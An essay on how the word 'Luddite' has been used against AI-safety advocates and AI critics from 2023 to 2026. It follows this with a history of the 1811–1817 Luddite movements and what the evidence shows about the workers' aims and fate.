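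In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter, signed by Musk among others, that called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. The selective sense of "Luddite" fitted this request much better than anything the award's winners had asked for in 2015. Yet Daniel Castro, who ran ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, complained mainly of exaggeration. "The sky is not falling, and Skynet is not on the horizon", he said in ITIF's *AI's Great "Pause" Debate* (2023), referring to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He added that a pause would give China an advantage. In *The Sky Is Not Falling* he accused many of the critics of "parroting doomsday scenarios", and in Faster, Please!'s *No to the AI Pause* he wrote of "Elon Musk and his acolytes".

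The American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, attacked the letter in similar terms. Its *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) proposed that the pause most needed was one on "dystopian AI thinking". Some of the letter's opponents, including the linguist Emily Bender, were also critics of the AI industry. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reports the complaint that the letter was hype and favoured the companies already selling the technology. "Luddite" did appear that spring in defence of the accused, when Fortune in May described the 2015 nominations as ironic, given who the nominees were.

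Atkinson's later writing is more about work than about survival. Atkinson (2023) told a US Senate forum in November that "Dystopian Job Predictions Are Wrong" and that change would probably be gradual. *Technology Fears and Scapegoats*, by Atkinson and Moschella, disputes 40 "myths" about privacy, jobs, AI and the wider economy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen endorsed the book with a call to reverse "today's anti-tech mindset". His phrase is close to the general sense of "Luddite", but he was describing a public mood and accused nobody by name.

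In December 2025, ITIF's president used the word again. In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, Atkinson (2025) wrote that "today's neo-Luddite, anti-corporate activists" wanted to slow AI, if not stop it, and joked about retreating to worker-owned communes in Hobbiton, the village in Tolkien's novels. He was answering people who expect the gains from AI to go to a few rich owners, as they believe happened with the gains from early factories, and he did not mention extinction. These opponents were much like the ones ITIF had started with in 2014, pundits who said that robots were killing jobs.

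Atkinson's treatment of the writer James Pethokoukis shows what he meant by the label. Pethokoukis had written in the *Washington Post* that British wages stagnated while productivity rose, the claim Atkinson was attacking. Atkinson called him a techno-optimist who had "surprisingly" given in to pessimism, and did not call him a neo-Luddite. Atkinson seems to have kept the label for people whose goal is to slow AI, and Pethokoukis was worried that policymakers might do so. This explains the choice better than favouritism towards an ally does, and on this reading Atkinson used the word consistently, in the selective sense.

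### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave four private lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. The *Washington Post* obtained recordings and reported on them on 10 October. According to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), he said in the opening lecture that the Antichrist of the 21st century "is a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer." He meant Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Thiel said that in earlier centuries the Antichrist would have been a mad scientist like Dr. Strangelove.

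The phrase "all science" makes this a charge of Luddism in the general sense, and the description is false of Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes a call Yudkowsky had recently made in *The Atlantic* for an international treaty to "put a simple stop to the race for superintelligence". Such a treaty would stop one important line of research and leave alone chemistry, medicine, spaceflight and much of computing. Thunberg campaigns against private jets and fossil-fuel investment, largely because of what climate scientists have found.

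Thiel also had good reason to know better. In 2005 he began funding Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute. The following year he, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit at Stanford, which became a regular meeting place for futurists and AI researchers. Gizmodo describes Yudkowsky as having said basically the same thing for decades, which suggests that he hasn't turned against technology since then.

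The more serious argument behind the insult is that a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need inspectors, penalties and some means of watching large computing centres, and a government could use those powers for other purposes. AFP reports that Thiel saw limits on technology as a route to global totalitarian rule. The risk of misuse is a reason to be careful about how a treaty is enforced, but it has no bearing on whether the treaty's supporters dislike science.

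*Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* (Lichtenberg, 2026), written after a closed-door talk in Paris, describes Thiel's later version of the Antichrist as a self-described protector who promises peace, safety and an end to technological risk. In an essay with Sam Wolfe in the religious journal *First Things*, Thiel made the Antichrist a technocrat who expands regulation worldwide. According to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Thiel was by then casting climate activists and AI safety researchers as the Antichrist's unwitting helpers, and had reportedly extended the accusation to Pope Leo XIV for his openness to regulating AI.

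The word "Luddite" doesn't appear in Lichtenberg's account of the essay, and it poorly describes a technocrat who regulates every industry on earth. The accusation had become much like ITIF's complaint about "aid and comfort". Lichtenberg objected that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. That is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but he could still be right about the dangers of world government despite having money at stake.

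### Friedberg and the fear for jobs

NPR reported that Friedberg called the prediction that AI will destroy jobs a "Luddite idea" and said it was "being disproven every single day". That second claim is too strong, because a day's employment figures can't disprove a forecast about the next ten years.

The first half of Friedberg's remark does not exactly fit any of the usual senses of "Luddite." Someone can predict job losses while building AI as fast as possible. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists economic disruption among the risks of the technology his company sells. The remark is closest to the historical sense, but the croppers and framework knitters acted on their fear.

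NPR turned to Brian Merchant, the self-described Luddite, for a reply. He said that prosecutors had tried from the beginning to make the machine-breakers look backward, and that business interests soon found the word useful. The word still works, he said, because "Nobody wants to be associated with a loser." His explanation has some merit. Soldiers and hangings defeated the original Luddites, so calling a modern critic a Luddite suggests that the critic is both wrong and going to lose, and the prospect of losing can put off allies who think the critic is right.

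### Other words from Washington

Officials in President Trump's second administration have attacked people who warn about AI in different terms. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Regulatory capture is when a company bends its industry's rules to its own advantage, usually against smaller competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance's call for beneficial AI (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

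According to Roytburg (2025), Sacks later blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In January 2026, he warned that America could lose the AI race because of "pessimism" (Bove, 2026).

Pessimism is close to Luddism in the general sense, but regulatory capture is almost the opposite of Luddism. A company that frightens legislators in order to corner the AI market must expect that market to be valuable. Anyone who believes Anthropic is doing this can't also believe that it wants to be rid of AI, and should not call its founders Luddites.

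### The backlash of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts that drew 173 million views, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10 percent. Amodei then published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. That request arguably fits the selective sense of "Luddite", though *The AI safety debate* (The Indian Express) notes that Amodei insists "pacing" does not mean stopping.

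The best-known answers used words other than "Luddite". Trump spoke of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Hindustan Times, and called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing and called his comments "panic-inducing". Moreno's charge is that Amodei frightens people without good reason, which can be true of someone who has no objection to technology.

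Johnston came closer than anyone else to counting the attacks. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. His examples include calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has funded much AI safety work.) None of these examples is the Luddite charge. But his figures don't show that "Luddite" was rare that month, because a keyword search finds only posts that contain the chosen words, and he chose accounts that were taking part in the attacks.

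Johnston found that many of the accounts making the attacks had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups that the industry funds, although some of the heaviest posters had no known ties. He thought the critics were themselves running the kind of well-funded campaign to shape opinion that they alleged. Both sides may well be running such campaigns, but that doesn't settle whose view of AI is right.

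The conservative outlet The Blaze made a better argument than most of the insults. Its article *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) says that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. Civilisation survived, the article argues, so the public should demand evidence before it believes the next forecast of catastrophe. That demand is sensible, but the example is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had warned of spam and forgery, both of which AI has since made cheaper, and had not predicted the end of civilisation.

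In November the psychologist Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguished AI safety from "AI doom". A critic who makes this distinction does not need to call anyone a Luddite. Such a critic can dismiss forecasts of extinction and still want engineers to build safe systems, much as Atkinson did at an ITIF event in June 2015.

### People who take the name with pride

In Finland, a newspaper column opened "I'm not a Luddite, but…". Kansan Uutiset's *Kone, valta ja vastarinta* suggests that this may be the safest way to begin a criticism of AI, because nobody can then use the word against the critic. Merchant, by contrast, smashed a printer in the Luddites' honour at a launch event for *Blood in the Machine*, his 2023 history of the movement.

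Others have also used the Luddite name approvingly. *We should all be Luddites*, published by the Brookings Institution, a mainstream Washington think tank, praises the machine-breakers for asking who controlled technological change. NPR found Luddite clubs spreading on American college campuses among students who grew up with smartphones and now avoid them, many because of social media's effects on mental health. In New York, anonymous activists organised a "Summer of Ludd", a series of events without social media.

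Two scientists, Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu, described an "AI Luddite" movement in Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* and called it "not so much anti-tech as pro-human". They wrote that its members want technology to support human creativity and the dignity of work, and want the people it affects to have a choice about it. Moore and Ogbunu sympathised with the movement but rejected its "extreme wing", which would refuse to use AI. "Like the Luddites from the past," they wrote, "we should demand ownership and control, not abstinence." They compared refusal to abstinence-only sex education, which leaves people ignorant without stopping them, and argued that poorer communities would lose tools that richer ones already use.

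Their account of what AI Luddites want does not mention human extinction. Several writers with similar complaints about AI companies go further and treat talk of extinction as advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who say their product could wipe out humanity are also saying that it deserves enormous investment, and that the fantasy distracts from damage AI is already doing. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) made a similar point for business readers. In Prospect, a British magazine, Jack Stilgoe of University College London warned that building regulations "around a future fantasy" would mean losing sight of where the real power lies. Nobody has measured how many self-described Luddites share this suspicion, and these articles are better evidence of a view common on the same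 side of politics than of what the movement believes.

Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* put the suspicion most rudely, assuring readers that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity". It complained that AI's insiders want the public to accept the technology as inevitable and never ask whether anyone should build it. Amodei's essay counts against part of this complaint, because he asked for slower progress, but the rest still applies because he intends to build the technology.

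In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) replied that these theories are clearly false. He wrote that AI experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before there was an industry. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. It isn't evidence against the milder claim that a sincere warning can also sell the product, because that depends on how investors hear the warning.

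The theory that the warnings are a sales pitch is the opposite of Atkinson's fear that they would deprive AI of funding. The investment boom fits Seymour's view better, but it could also have happened if investors had ignored the warnings.

These two groups want different things and disagree about what AI is. Yudkowsky wants a treaty because he thinks AI could become too capable for anyone to control. A student in a Luddite club may only want to be free of her phone, and the writer at Defector regards the idea of a lethal AI as a joke. They can still become political allies. According to The Blaze, organisers had planned for Coxon to appear at a "pro-human" event with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and the nationalist Steve Bannon, but he withdrew.

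## What letters, petitions and trials show the Luddites wanted

Admirers of the Luddites often say that the Luddites had nothing against machines. Binfield, the editor of their letters, told Smithsonian Magazine that they "were totally fine with machines", a remark quoted in Liberal England (2017), a British political blog. By his account, they only wanted the machines to make good products and to be run by workers who had served an apprenticeship and earned decent wages. If he is right, the original Luddites were not opponents of technology, which is what the word usually means now.

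Framework knitters in the Midlands, croppers in Yorkshire and cotton workers in Lancashire and Cheshire broke different machines for different reasons. Binfield's description fits the knitters fairly well, but not the croppers.

### Anonymous letters and sworn evidence

Binfield collected nearly 200 texts from the three regions, including threats, declarations and verse. The threatening letters are anonymous, and anyone with a grudge could sign himself Ned Ludd, so nobody can be sure that a particular writer ever broke a machine. A letter shows what one person demanded, or what he thought would frighten the recipient, but not how many others agreed with him.

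The petitioners gave their names, but they were trying to persuade Parliament, so they had reason to stress complaints that it might act on, such as fraud against customers. The accused at the trials had good reason to say nothing about their aims, because explaining an attack would have meant admitting to it. *The trial of the men accused of attacking Rawfolds Mill* (2013), a post on the Luddite Bicentenary blog, reports that all eight defendants pleaded not guilty.

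Navickas (2005), in *The search for 'General Ludd'*, notes that historians rely on material from magistrates' spies, trial witnesses, prosecutors and a secret committee of Parliament. She argues that Luddism had no clear aims or united organisation, only a shared story that sustained its participants and supporters. If she is right, we can't say what "the Luddites" as a whole wanted, though we may be able to say what those in one trade in one county wanted.

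### The Midlands knitters

Many framework knitters rented their stocking frames, either from a hosier (the merchant who employed them) or from an investor who had bought frames to let. A knitter lived on the price he got for each piece, less the rent, so a hosier could cut his income by lowering the price or raising the rent.

A good stocking came off the frame already shaped to the leg. On a wide frame, a knitter could instead make a large sheet of fabric, which other workers cut up and sewed into stockings. These "cut-ups" were cheap but flimsy. The work also took less skill, so hosiers could give it to "colts", people who had not completed the seven-year apprenticeship the law required. Trained knitters' rates fell, and the poor goods ruined the reputation of their trade.

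Writers disagree about whether the machines the Luddites attacked were new. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, held that the Midlands Luddites were not attacking new machinery. The poet Lord Byron, who had just visited Nottinghamshire, told the House of Lords in February 1812 that one kind of frame let a single man do the work of many. Both could be right if hosiers were putting an old type of frame to a new use.

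Thomas Large, a knitter for 17 years, described the trade to a House of Commons committee that May. He made silk stockings and gloves and earned between 10½ and 15 shillings a week. According to the summary in Luddite Bicentenary's *Parliamentary Select Committee on the Framework-knitters Petition commences* (2012), he said that the number of frames at work in the trade had fallen from 1,200 in 1807 to 150. He blamed the wartime blockades and, above all, "single-press" lace, in which the maker looped the thread once instead of twice. This lace lost its shape in the wash, but some manufacturers sold it as the best quality.

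Large wanted Parliament to ban single-press lace, regulate frame rents and limit the number of frames for rent. He accepted that the limit would leave fewer people in the trade. None of this suggests he disliked machines, but he was asking Parliament to protect established knitters, which would do some harm to newcomers and to customers who wanted cheap lace.

The frame-breakers' demands were much like Large's. On 1 January 1812 an unknown writer issued a declaration from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest", and Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* reproduces an abridged text. The writer promised to destroy frames that made certain shoddy articles and any frame whose owner did not pay the price agreed between masters and workmen. For some kinds of lace he gave the year of the price list, 1809 or 1810. He also threatened frames of every kind if the workers on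 them were not paid in coin.

That last demand concerned a practice that John Smith, the member for Nottingham, described to the Commons in February. Some masters paid in cloth, shoes or food and overvalued the goods, so a worker nominally earning twenty shillings might get only fifteen shillings' worth. Smith later corrected reports of his speech, saying that the poorer masters did this, not most masters, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

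Under the declaration's rules, a frame could be a target because its owner underpaid, while an identical frame beside it was safe. The frame-breakers seem to have followed such rules at least some of the time. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson quotes a newspaper report from December 1811 about intruders who found six frames in a house, broke four and left the two whose owners had not cut their rates. Binfield writes that early in the dispute, in February 1811, knitters disabled wide frames without wrecking them by removing the jack wires. People who wanted to get rid of all frames would hardly have taken such care.

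The declaration's author also claimed a legal right to break frames. Charles II had granted the framework knitters a charter in 1663, and the writer said that it empowered them to destroy frames that made goods in a "fraudulent and deceitful manner". He therefore declared void a 1788 Act that made frame-breaking a felony. The knitters' company did still have some power under the charter. According to Binfield, it could search workshops and prosecute sellers of bad goods, and in 1808 it won a case against a man who had set up in the trade without being a member. No trade company could cancel an Act of Parliament, but the claim shows that the writer wanted rules for his trade and believed, or wanted others to believe, that the law was on his side.

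### Henson's bill

Gravenor Henson, a leader of the Nottingham knitters, asked Parliament for rules of this kind. He and the United Committee of Framework-knitters spent more than five months lobbying for a bill against fraud in the trade and abuses in the payment of wages.

Luddite Bicentenary's *The second Parliamentary report into the Framework-knitters petitions is released* (2012) records that the Commons committee admitted basing its first report almost entirely on one side's evidence. After hearing the Nottingham hosiers, its members still believed knitters suffered unfair deductions from their pay, but they thought trade should mostly "find its own level". They recommended dropping some of the clauses on hosiery, keeping rules for lace, and letting the whole law expire early in 1815 unless Parliament renewed it.

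The Lords rejected even this version in one afternoon, on 24 July 1812. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reprints the speeches. The Earl of Lauderdale said that if Parliament set a minimum wage, masters would dismiss their workmen whenever trade was slack. He compared the ban on a cheap article to forbidding worsted stockings on the assumption that everyone would wear silk. This was a fair objection to the ban, since many buyers preferred a poor article to none, but it did not address the grievance of a knitter whose employer paid him in overpriced shoes.

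The Earl of Liverpool, by then prime minister, recommended laissez-faire and said Britain owed its superiority in manufactures to machinery. Lord Holland warned of countries where meddling laws had destroyed manufactures that once used machinery. Both men treated a request to regulate a trade as a threat to machines, though the clauses Lauderdale had attacked were about wages and the quality of goods.

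### The Yorkshire croppers

Knitters needed frames to do their job, but the shearing frame took the croppers' job away. Croppers cut the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill, a machine that raised the surface ready for cutting, had been illegal since the reign of Edward VI in the sixteenth century. Binfield says that the shearing frame, which did the cutting, could not match the best handwork, but someone with much less skill could run it.

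Parliament had looked into the woollen trade in 1806, when Yorkshire's clothiers asked it to enforce old laws on apprenticeship and on the number of looms under one roof. The clothiers were small masters who made cloth at home with a few helpers, and they feared that large factories would turn independent masters into wage-earners. They did not oppose machinery, and regularly took their wool and cloth to public mills that had expensive machines for hire.

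The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* called this fear "wholly without foundation", at least for the present. The committee found that the factories it had heard about made at most 8,000 pieces of cloth a year, while Yorkshire's output of broad cloth alone had risen from 190,332 pieces in 1792 to 300,237 in 1805. It added that even if merchants had been setting up factories, the law should not necessarily have stopped them, because a man had a right to use his capital as he chose. Better evidence of the danger might therefore have made little difference to the committee's advice.

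In 1809 Parliament repealed the ban on gig mills, the one statute that protected the croppers' work. The croppers had no royal charter to appeal to. Early in 1812 a leaflet from "General Ludd Commander of the Army of Redressers" called on croppers, weavers and the general public to take up arms against the king, his son and their ministers. A letter to a Huddersfield master named Smith ordered him to pull down his "detestable Shearing Frames" and demanded an Act against "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality", meaning machinery that harmed ordinary people.

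That phrase allows for harmless machines, so even this angry letter does not attack all technology. But under its terms Smith could not keep his shearing frames by paying better wages. Owners in Nottinghamshire could often protect their frames by paying the agreed price, but those in Yorkshire had to get rid of theirs. Local magistrates understood this and advised woollen manufacturers to take their machines down. Joseph Foster of Horbury refused, and on 9 April up to three hundred Luddites set fire to his mill, according to Navickas's *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*.

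Two nights after the Horbury fire, Luddites attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, near Liversedge. Cartwright had workers and soldiers waiting inside, and they shot two of the attackers dead. On 28 April a small group fatally shot another mill owner, William Horsfall, on the road over Crosland Moor.

The evidence about why they killed him comes largely from one of them, Benjamin Walker, who worked in the same cropping shop as George Mellor, the alleged leader. Luddite Bicentenary summarises his testimony that, after the failure at Rawfolds, Mellor said the only way left was to shoot the masters. His account is believable, but he avoided hanging by giving it, and Dickens Journals Online says that a reward of £2,000 had tempted him. He never got the money and ended up a beggar in London, according to Executed Today. William Thorpe, one of the three men the jury convicted, declared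 that witnesses had given false evidence against him. The murder shows that some Luddites were willing to kill, but Walker's testimony can't show that croppers in general approved.

### Lancashire and Cheshire

Cotton workers around Manchester objected to power looms, which employers were using to push down the wages of skilled weavers. The weavers had tried and failed to organise in 1808. Binfield also found papers showing that Luddites acted to defend the spinning trade, which earlier historians had missed.

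Food was at least as urgent. Navickas gives the average price of wheat in May 1812 as 126 shillings a quarter, double the yearly average of the 1790s. The looms stood in large factories that a dozen men with hammers could not easily enter at night, and the attacks often coincided with food riots, which supplied the crowds. People may have joined these crowds because they hated the looms or because their children were hungry, and no list of those arrested can show which.

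By the summer the unrest in Lancashire and Cheshire had merged into attempts to form larger trade unions and win political reform. It faded after a court at Lancaster acquitted dozens of accused Luddites and the government offered pardons to men who swore loyalty.

### Troops, the hanging law and Byron

The government sent soldiers first. Richard Ryder, the Home Secretary, told the Commons on 14 February 1812 that 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry had gone to Nottingham in under four weeks, more than for any earlier local disturbance (Hansard). By then, frame-breakers had destroyed nearly 1,000 frames. Hobsbawm says the force later grew to 12,000 across the Luddite districts, more than Wellington took to the Peninsula to fight the French in 1808.

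Soldiers could do little against men who quietly broke a frame in an isolated cottage and left within minutes, so Ryder proposed to make frame-breaking a hanging offence. The existing penalty was 14 years' transportation overseas, and critics pointed out that nobody had yet been prosecuted under that law. Sir Samuel Romilly, a lawyer who campaigned against the death penalty, asked the House to investigate first. According to Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, he doubted that any member knew whether the rioters were angry about ill-treatment or wanted to destroy machinery that replaced labour.

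Ministers also disagreed about the cause of the riots. Ryder assured the Commons that they were connected only with disputes between masters and journeymen. He traced them to a boom in exports to South America, during which outsiders had bought frames to rent out, and to the unemployment that followed when the market failed. In the Lords, the Lord Chancellor blamed the workers' "mistaken notion" that improved machinery harmed them.

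Byron made his first speech in the Lords against the bill, on 27 February. Two days earlier he had written to Lord Holland that Holland might think him "half a frame-breaker", according to the introduction to King's Collections' exhibition on Byron. In the speech he condemned the violence, but said that only absolute want could have driven honest people to it. He said sarcastically that the workmen had been foolish enough to think the welfare of the poor mattered more than the enrichment of a few. He said the improved frames had put men out of work to make inferior goods for export, which were now rotting in warehouses. But he thought the deeper cause was eighteen years of war.

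Byron also argued that witnesses who would not inform on their neighbours when the penalty was transportation would be even less likely to do so when it was death. To convict a starving man under such a law, he said, the court would need "Twelve Butchers for a Jury" and a judge like Jeffreys, notorious for his hangings in the 1680s. Byron opposed the government he was attacking and had stayed only briefly in the county, so he is not a neutral witness. But he and Ryder both put much of the blame on lost markets, and they had no political reason to agree.

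The Lords voted 32 to 17 against a short delay, and the bill became law on 20 March. Under the Frame Breaking Act, anyone who deliberately broke a stocking or lace frame could be hanged. A knitter who found that somebody had broken a rented frame in his house had to tell the owner within 24 hours and a magistrate within 48. The Act was due to lapse in March 1814, and in December 1813 the Attorney General proposed a permanent bill to replace it.

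The best-known executions took place in Yorkshire, where the Act hardly applied because it covered hosiery and lace but not cloth shearing. Special judges sat at York from 2 to 12 January 1813. Mellor, Thorpe and Thomas Smith were hanged on 8 January for killing Horsfall. Executed Today's *14 Luddites at York* reports that fourteen more men were hanged on 16 January, some of them for the attack on Rawfolds. The eight croppers tried for that attack were aged 22 to 32. The judges also sentenced men for administering secret oaths, which was a felony even if the person who took the oath never touched a machine.

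Binfield argues that the way Luddism ended shows that machinery was not its main cause. The government lifted the trade restrictions, food became somewhat cheaper, and some employers made concessions. The argument works well for the Midlands but is less convincing for Yorkshire, where gunfire and mass hangings could also have stopped a movement whose only complaint was about machines.

### Ned Ludd and ITIF's history

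In its one-sentence history of the Luddites, ITIF said that a man named Ned Ludd led a movement against mechanized looms. Nobody has found evidence of such a leader. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* calls him mythical. If the Leicestershire workman of the legend was real, he would have been about fifty by 1811, and nothing connects him with the attacks.

Real people used Ludd's name. In one story, a commander calling himself Ned Ludd led stockingers, or knitters, from the woods near Bulwell in November 1811. Somebody else was "General Ludd" in Yorkshire, and a writer in Nottinghamshire issued orders from "King Lud". The name was useful because anyone who wanted to frighten an employer could take it, and the authorities could not arrest Ludd himself.

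Mechanized looms were a main target only in Lancashire and Cheshire, though Luddites are often thought of as loom-breakers. The stocking frame is not a loom, because it knits loops instead of weaving threads across each other, and it ran on the knitter's own strength. The croppers attacked machines for finishing cloth that weavers had already made. A much-used picture of Luddites smashing a machine may have encouraged the mistake. *Yorkshire Luddism* (Hargreaves, 2012) shows that the machine in the picture is a Jacquard loom and that the picture can't date from the time of the riots.

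These errors weaken ITIF's case less than they might seem to, because a cropper who burned a mill to keep out shearing frames fits ITIF's definition of a Luddite whether or not he had a leader called Ludd.

### What historians have made of them

Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters scattered across dozens of villages could not easily picket a hosier, and they had no strike fund, so they always risked someone going on working. Breaking the frames ensured that the work stopped. Hobsbawm quotes the town clerk of Nottingham, who wrote in 1814 that most firms controlled their workmen by renting them frames, and that destroying the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce such firms.

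This explains much about Nottinghamshire, including why knitters sometimes helped to destroy the frames they worked on. Hobsbawm is less convincing when he treats the neighbours' silence as proof of their sympathy. The proclamation held by the National Archives, dated 23 December 1811, threatened death to anyone who informed on the frame-breakers and to any constable who made enquiries. Some neighbours probably kept quiet because they agreed with the frame-breakers, and others because they were afraid.

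Thompson put more emphasis on law and politics. In a passage Navickas quotes, he called Luddism the "crisis point" at which the state abandoned laws protecting workers and imposed a free market on them against their will. The repeal of 1809 and Liverpool's speech on Henson's bill strongly support this view. Thompson also believed that some Luddites were preparing a revolution. Malcolm Thomis, in *The Luddites* (1970), saw an industrial dispute and doubted that a revolutionary underground was behind it.

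For Nottinghamshire, Thomis has the better case, since even the Home Secretary saw only a quarrel between masters and men. Yorkshire is harder to judge. The leaflet about the king was openly revolutionary, men swore secret oaths, and Luddites reportedly drilled at the edge of Soothill Wood in June 1812. But a single radical may have written the leaflet, and magistrates got much of their information about secret meetings from informers. The men who stole guns may have been planning a rising, another attack like the one at Rawfolds, or a robbery.

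Adrian Randall's *Before the Luddites* (1991) shows how long and hard the woollen workers of Yorkshire and the West of England had defended the customary rules of their trades in the decades before 1811, which makes the violence of 1812 look less like a sudden panic. In 1802 the shearmen of Wiltshire, who did the same work as croppers, burned hay-ricks, barns and mills to stop mechanisation. Hobsbawm cites an 1816 petition in which the petitioners recalled that Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames in wartime, though their number was now "Increasing Every Day". Workers in two distant counties had attacked the same machines ten years apart, so it is hard to blame the Yorkshire violence on a few bad employers.

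Kirkpatrick Sale took the view furthest from Hobsbawm's. In *Rebels against the Future* (1995), as Binfield describes it, he reinterpreted Luddism as general resistance to technology. The knitters' demands give him little support, because the knitters wanted to keep using frames on better terms. One case outside the textile trades may support him. On 10 May 1812 somebody burned a threshing machine in a barn at Soothill, and the postmaster of Leeds blamed the croppers for a fire in that area which may have been the same one. If croppers were burning farm machinery, they were doing more than defending their own trade. But Navickas notes that nobody was caught, and the postmaster said there had been no threatening letter.

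Most of today's self-described Luddites know the movement's history through Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023). The book argues that the Luddites understood technology well and fought the factory owners who used it to take away their livelihoods, and it compares those owners with the heads of modern technology companies. Its distinction between a machine and an employer's use of it fits the knitters, because the frame-breakers tried to distinguish honest hosiers from cheats who could own the same kind of frame.

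It fits the croppers much less well. A shearing frame was meant to finish cloth with less skilled labour, so even a kind owner who used one would need fewer croppers. Merchant could reply that the croppers objected to who got the savings. Thompson mentions proposals from before the riots to introduce the machines gradually, or to tax machine-finished cloth and spend the money on men looking for work. Some croppers might have accepted such a bargain, but nobody in power offered them one, and by 1812 the letters from Yorkshire were demanding that the frames come down.

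Even this evidence is consistent with the claim that Luddites did not oppose machines "as such", because the croppers attacked particular machines and are not known to have objected to spinning machinery or steam engines. But the claim is then much weaker than it sounds, since it means only that they were not Luddites in the general sense. There is little doubt that the croppers were Luddites in the selective sense, because they wanted to keep a particular invention out of their trade and some of them were prepared to kill to do so.

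## What economic history says about whether the Luddites were mistaken

People who use "Luddite" as an insult assume that the Luddites were wrong about machines. The Luddites could have been wrong about whether machines would ruin workers like them, or about whether machines would make society poorer. The usual case against them, as in the Cato Institute's *Does More Technology Create Unemployment*, is that technology went on, "despite their efforts", to lift most of humanity above subsistence for the first time. That is a good answer to the claim that machines would make society poorer, but it doesn't address what happened to the croppers, weavers and knitters.

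### The croppers count themselves

The croppers, or cloth-dressers, left unusually good figures. In February 1817, those from Leeds and nearby asked the House of Commons for restraints on the machines or some other help. They had counted themselves three times in six months, and Hansard for 11 February prints the results.

| Date | No work | Part work | Full work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 1816 | 1,043 (31.2%) | 1,380 (41.3%) | 922 (27.6%) | 3,345 |
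| 28 October 1816 | 1,166 (34.5%) | 1,352 (40.0%) | 860 (25.5%) | 3,378 |
| 3 February 1817 | 1,170 (34.6%) | 1,445 (42.8%) | 763 (22.6%) | 3,378 |

By February fewer than one in four had full work, and those on part work averaged no more than 5 to 10 shillings a week. The petitioners blamed the machines. They said Yorkshire had five gig mills and at most 100 pairs of machine-driven shears in 1806, and now had 72 gig mills and 1,462 pairs. The number of machine-driven shears had grown almost fifteenfold in eleven years. Thompson uses the same figures, though the French edition of his chapter on the Luddites, *Une armée de justiciers*, misprints the 1,170 unemployed as 170.

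The petitioners did the counting themselves and wanted help, so they had a reason to make things look bad. Trade was also depressed after the war, as they admitted, and the count doesn't distinguish men displaced by machines from men waiting for orders. An 1841 account that Thompson quotes suggests that the slump caused much of the immediate harm. According to that account, all 1,733 croppers in Leeds were in full work in 1814, when machines had already been spreading for years.

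But the croppers were right on the first claim, because their trade did not come back when the slump ended. By 1841, according to the same account, a fairly small number of workers finished all the woollen cloth in Leeds. Most were boys earning 5 to 8 shillings a week, with a few men earning 10 to 14. The former croppers had become watchmen, water-carriers and scavengers, or sold oranges, cakes, ribbons and boot polish.

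They were less convincing about everyone else. The petition said that machines dressed cloth no better and no more cheaply than hands. If so, it is hard to see why mill owners had paid for more than 1,300 extra pairs of shears. The parliamentary committee of 1806 had concluded that gig mills worked at least as well as hands, according to an older history, *The Industrial Revolution*.

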